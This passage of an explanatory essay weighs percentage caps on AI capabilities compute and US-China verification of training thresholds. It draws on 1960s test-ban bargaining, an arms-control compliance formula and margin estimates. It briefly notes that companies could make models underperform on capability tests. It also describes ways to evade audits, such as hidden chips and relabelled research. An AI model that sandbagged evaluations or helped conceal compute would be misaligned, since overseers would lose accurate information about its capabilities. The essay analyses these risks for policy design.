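| Checking for misuse | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

Companies can also train on the output of models that serve customers. Dean and Larsen elsewhere give the capabilities shares as 66 and 20 per cent, probably because they count that use as well.

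The starting point is realistic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, based on figures from shortly before the end of the year. R&D therefore took about 60 per cent of the two combined, though the R&D figure includes safety research and the share is of spending, not computing time.

A company would start by logging every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long and with what data. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems would then classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle.

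Every two weeks or so, each company would publish the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random and weighted by compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish all this where false statements can be punished. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later using financial disclosures.

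Companies already do part of this voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed to make three measures public, one of which was the allocation of compute.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. MIRI's international agreement is one of the two such policies they mention.

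### How a percentage drifts

A limit set as a share of a company's compute doesn't need revising when the company buys more chips, but it also lets the amount of capabilities research keep growing. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent initially reduces that research by a factor of 4.3. If the company doubles its total compute every year, it will return to the original amount in about 25 months, with better algorithms.

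A percentage cap also allows very large training runs. A company with a million H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could do 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours using 15 per cent of them. So the cap slows a company relative to its current pace, whereas MIRI's limit is meant to keep everyone below a level that might be dangerous. If companies are already close to that level, 15 per cent could still be too much.

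Applying the same percentage cap to every country would preserve the existing gaps between them. If American companies had five times as many chips as Chinese ones, a 15 per cent cap on both would let the Americans use five times as many chips for capabilities research. China might ask for a higher percentage, and the two governments would again be bargaining over a number.

The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares according to measurements of how fast AI was improving, which might correct the drift. But this requires agreed capability tests, and a company could make its models underperform on them to avoid a stricter share. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would begin reallocation only after automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, so its proposal needs a threshold before it can use a share.

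Another relative rule would limit which models can help with AI research. Under one version, a company could use only models it had finished training at least nine months earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, this would slow progress less than limits on compute shares at first, and more once AI was very capable. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A delay doesn't require a FLOP figure, but somebody still has to choose its length.

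### How accurate a reported share could be

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the 6 per cent refers to. If it means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research could really be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than allowed. If it means 6 per cent of the reported share, the true figure could be no higher than about 16 per cent.

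The estimate is about companies under audit, and nobody has yet tested it against a government that controls both the company and the records. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

Lifland explains that auditors have to verify a company's total number of chips as well as the share used for each purpose, since the company could do forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 15 per cent of them for capabilities research. If it has another 20,000 hidden chips doing the same work, the real share is 35,000 out of 120,000, or 29 per cent. Checking a relative target therefore requires an absolute count of chips, even though the rule contains no absolute number.

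Outside estimates could help check a declared total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the group estimates the compute used by five leading developers, including on chips they rent from other companies. All five are American, so the method would need extending to developers in other countries before it could help with a treaty.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

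The most important convention left in a relative target is the definition of capabilities research. Suppose a company complies with a 15 per cent cap by putting 14 per cent of its compute into work that everyone agrees is capabilities research and 11 per cent into what it calls safety research. A rival government could argue that the safety work also made the models more capable, which would raise the share to 25 per cent and put the company in breach. Much research serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

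Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't advance capabilities much through work the definition leaves out. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that restricting the activities a definition covers must substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, because wrongly including harmless work does less damage than wrongly leaving out work that speeds up AI. They would worry little about activities that use hardly any compute.

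Serving customers also needs limits, because a company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Instead of defining safety research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the compute they set aside for it. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to do little harm if companies misused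 all of it, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent if the arrangement worked.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research, would meet all their requirements. They reject it because they want companies to have compute left for safety work and for customers, whose use of the models spreads knowledge of what AI can do. Two governments that couldn't agree on which projects were harmless might still prefer it, since their inspectors would only have to check whether the chips were running.

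## When an agreed number is credible between states that distrust each other

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and could not agree how many times a year each could inspect the other's territory. The Americans asked for seven and the Soviets offered three. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from seismology. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes both as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. He thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

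Both governments had changed their figures repeatedly, as a chronology in TIME and other records from the period show.

| Date | Washington's figure | Moscow's figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4, according to press reports | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a narrower treaty | None |

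Better seismology explains some of the fall in the number of inspections the United States demanded. In 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in detection had made American insistence on them look unwarranted, although the government still believed that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests under five kilotons. Bargaining explains much of the rest. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy wrote that he had cut his demand to between eight and ten inspections and had hoped for a matching concession. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that inspections were generally unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to get an agreement.

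The two men also disagreed about what the Americans had already offered. Arthur Dean, who led the American negotiators, had discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of an official history, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. That "two" may have been the source of the smaller number.

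*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, put the next Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years. In July Khrushchev withdrew his own offer of inspections. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspections. Underground tests of any size remained legal until a 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976.

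### How much undetected cheating is acceptable

Verification is adequate when it is good enough for a government to accept the remaining risk of undetected cheating. Some risk always remains, so a government has to decide how large a violation must be to matter. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that officials argue about this within governments as well as between them. Kennedy's advisers, for example, disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

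American presidents have also applied different standards for verification. In the late 1970s, Jimmy Carter's officials defended SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, while conceding that the Soviet Union might get away with some cheating. They argued that the United States would discover any violation in time to respond if it was large enough to change the nuclear balance, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. Ronald Reagan's administration then demanded "effective" instead of "adequate" verification, a stricter test that put more emphasis on inspections inside the other country, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

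These standards could produce opposite verdicts on the same compute treaty, even from the same evidence. Suppose American intelligence can reliably detect Chinese training runs above 10^25 FLOP but not smaller ones. An official using Carter's standard would ask whether a hidden run below that size could change the balance of power, and might accept the treaty if it couldn't. An official using Reagan's standard might reject the treaty until inspectors could enter Chinese data centres.

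Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a 1999 book with the same title as van der Vink and Paine's article, traces how American assumptions about verification made stable agreements on nuclear testing harder to reach. Daley uses her history to argue that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions but doesn't settle which one is right. His example is cavity decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well a government could use it in secret, because it would need suitable rock and would have to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without leaving other traces. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions that made evasion easiest and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult evasion would be and what would happen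 to a government that got caught.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided part of this argument by limiting what they could observe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first SALT agreement limited missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. Satellites could count launchers, but counting warheads would have required inspections that the Soviet Union refused. Launchers were a proxy for destructive power, as training compute is for dangerous capability, and the proxy got worse in a similar way. During the 1970s both countries put more warheads on each missile, so the same number of launchers could destroy more targets.

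### The conflict between transparency and security

A government can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect, but the rival may learn more than it needs to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage, and sometimes no arrangement can do both.

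They argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could monitor reliably.

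Coe and Vaynman also give a formula for when a state will keep a promise not to arm if its rival can watch it only from outside. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the state complies if

[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and q is the chance that the rival notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the rival could offer for compliance, which a cheating state would lose once the rival discovered the cheating. G is how much better off the cheating state would be after succeeding than after getting caught, and k is the cost of trying.

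Suppose p is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 50, the rival needs a 33 per cent chance of noticing the effort. If G is 100, it needs 89 per cent. Above 110, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheat might succeed before the rival could react. These invented numbers show why the value of a lead in AI matters so much. Daley similarly says that a country expecting a lead to become permanent would have little reason to join an agreement that gave its rival warning.

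Opening data centres to inspectors would make violations easier to notice. It would also give the inspecting state information to exploit if it later broke the agreement, which makes breaking it more tempting. Two governments could avoid this problem by choosing a limit that each could check with its own satellites, as spies had checked the warships. Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. Such a site could do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, so the limit would be roughly 100 times MIRI's.

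Coe and Vaynman disagree with scholars such as Gallagher, who put more weight on domestic politics. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. The 1963 talks support both views. Khrushchev said more than three inspections would amount to spying, while Kennedy wrote in his letter that "the concern of our Congress" was among his reasons for wanting inspections at all. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements easier to reach. That fits the breakthrough on the 150-kiloton limit under Gorbachev.

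### Daley's example and the loop he describes

Daley examines an agreement between the United States and China that is less ambitious than a ban. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a chosen amount of compute and let the other monitor it. A run above the threshold would be illegal only if its developer failed to declare it or evaded monitoring. The agreement would aim to reduce the chance that either government suddenly discovers the other has a much more capable model.

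National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive limited reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the body could ask for access to a site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what consequences would follow.

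Even these limited reports could expose secrets. A list of chips and how busy they are could show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where it had shortages, and which sites did military work. A series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. China would have some reason to worry. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued AI talks with China partly for what they could reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

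Daley argues that fear of spying reinforces itself. A government afraid of spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side unsure whether that government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which would give inspectors more access and so increase the fear of spying. AI makes this cycle worse because the same systems that help analysts find a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from the data. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn in ten years from records it hands over today.

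The loop seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real compute agreement, and it doesn't always hold. The joint nuclear measurements of 1988 gave each side both more access and more confidence. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system would release an answer about compliance and as little else as possible, and the inspected country could check what the other side had collected and kept. He acknowledges that this is still conjecture when the opponent is a capable state.

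He also wants engineers from both countries to test monitoring methods before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the treaty that eventually banned all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. In that time, better algorithms would make almost any compute threshold obsolete.

### Conditions for trusting an arbitrary figure

A compute threshold without a physical basis could still be credible if both governments counted compute in the same way, caught violations before they mattered, and left a margin between the threshold and the dangerous level. The threshold would also have to apply equally to both, and a developer should have little to gain by staying just under it.

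The counting rule is probably the easiest part to settle, even though published rules can give counts that differ sevenfold for the same run. Negotiators can write down a definition and try it on sample runs. The SALT II negotiators agreed on counting rules. But the definition should be written down early. In 1962, American and Soviet officials disagreed about whether somebody had said "two to four" or "eight to ten".

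Catching violations in time is harder. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and one with 10,000 could finish it in three days. Inspectors therefore need to know about a site, and preferably have monitors inside it, before the run starts. Seismologists could detect a nuclear test afterwards and still be in time, because one illegal explosion didn't give a country a new arsenal. A finished AI model can be copied and used at once, and Daley says that finding out after this has happened doesn't serve as a warning.

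Even when two governments accept the same number, the rule can burden one more than the other. Inspections revealed more in the Soviet Union than in the United States, because the Soviet government kept much more of its territory closed to foreigners. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

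A limit on the size of new training runs might meet China's objection better than equal percentage caps would, because the country with more chips couldn't train larger models under it. Each country would still keep the models it already had. American policy also aims to keep a lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

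### How long the margin lasts

Suppose danger begins at m times the smallest run that inspectors can catch. If better methods make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years danger begins at m/g^t times that run. The margin disappears when g^t equals m, which happens after

t = ln(m)/ln(g) years

If training runs become dangerous at 100 times the size of the smallest run that inspectors can catch, the margin lasts 4.2 years when efficiency triples each year and 2 years when it grows tenfold each year. The last column uses Scher's highest average estimate of progress.

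| Danger begins at | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the smallest detectable run | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The formula uses the smallest training run inspectors can detect, not the treaty limit, because a cheater can get away with any run smaller than that. If the treaty limit is higher than the smallest detectable run, negotiators should measure the margin from the limit instead, since anyone can legally train up to it.

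A rough example shows the value of giving inspectors more access. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the leading models of late 2026 took roughly 10^27 FLOP to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Suppose danger begins at about that level, and the largest run a country could hide is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in a year. The danger level is then about 80 times the largest hidden run. That margin would last four years if efficiency tripled each year, or a little under two if it grew tenfold each year.

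If inspections inside data centres could reduce the largest hidden run to 10^24 FLOP, the margin would be 1,000-fold and last 6.3 or 3 years. The extra access would add between one and a little over two years. Each government could weigh that time against the secrets inspectors might learn. But the estimate depends heavily on the amount of compute at which danger begins, which nobody knows. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the margin without inspections lasts only 11 to 23 months.

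Faster chips would shorten these times. If the computing power of a hidden site of a given size doubled every two years, a 100-fold margin would last 3.2 years instead of 4.2 at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, and 1.7 years instead of 2 at the faster rate. Governments would also need part of that time to investigate and respond. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons.

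Better detection would make the margin last longer. If the size of the smallest run that inspectors could catch halved each year, a 100-fold margin would last more than 11 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress but less than three at the faster rate, so inspectors can't count on detection improving fast enough to keep up.

Developers can also erode the margin legally. A training run just below the limit achieves almost as much as one just above it, and the developer can then give the finished model far more inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, 10,000 times the usual inference compute can be worth about 630 times as much training compute. For tasks where that held, a 1,000-fold margin would shrink to less than twofold, and the remainder would be gone in about five months if efficiency tripled each year. A treaty that limited training but not inference would probably fail this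 condition.

### A line for warnings and a line for bans

A threshold that triggers a declaration doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. Daley calls training compute a "warning indicator", not a measure of capability. If the leading models take 10^27 FLOP, a duty to declare training runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would give notice of either country's largest projects. The lower figure would expose more harmless work to the other side, but both governments could correct that later. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades despite complaints that it is wrong.

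A threshold is much harder to justify for a ban, because a government gives up whatever the forbidden runs would have achieved and might ask why it should do so for a number that nobody can show to be right. Sacks raised a version of this complaint about a proposed American safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said was about 100 times below the leading models and could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A rival government could make the same argument to seek a higher limit or to leave the agreement.

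Other sceptics doubt that a better number would help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement, and keeps observing the terms long after the other side has stopped. But Washington also appears to have made the opposite mistake when it openly accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. The argument about critical capabilities is harder to answer, and the Coe and Vaynman formula leads to the same conclusion when the gain from cheating is large enough.

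Much therefore depends on how decisive each government thinks a lead in AI would be. If both expect a rival to catch up within months, a declared threshold could reduce the risk of a panicked response while requiring them to give up fairly little. If either expects a lead to become permanent, it has a strong reason to cheat or stay out, and even an exact physical threshold wouldn't change that. Scher and colleagues are counting on governments to fear superintelligence more than they fear losing the race.

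### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but neither government's public statements mention a limit on training compute. In Beijing in May, the presidents agreed to begin the talks. Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

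The two governments use different names for the dialogue and describe its agenda differently. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China calls it an AI dialogue and the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. The governments also hadn't said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert.

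After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The two sides would have to decide which actions count as major, another threshold with no obvious natural value. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the discussion.

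Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. It groups the methods into oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure. The abstract doesn't propose a compute figure. It says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with the authorities and companies that would have to carry them out.
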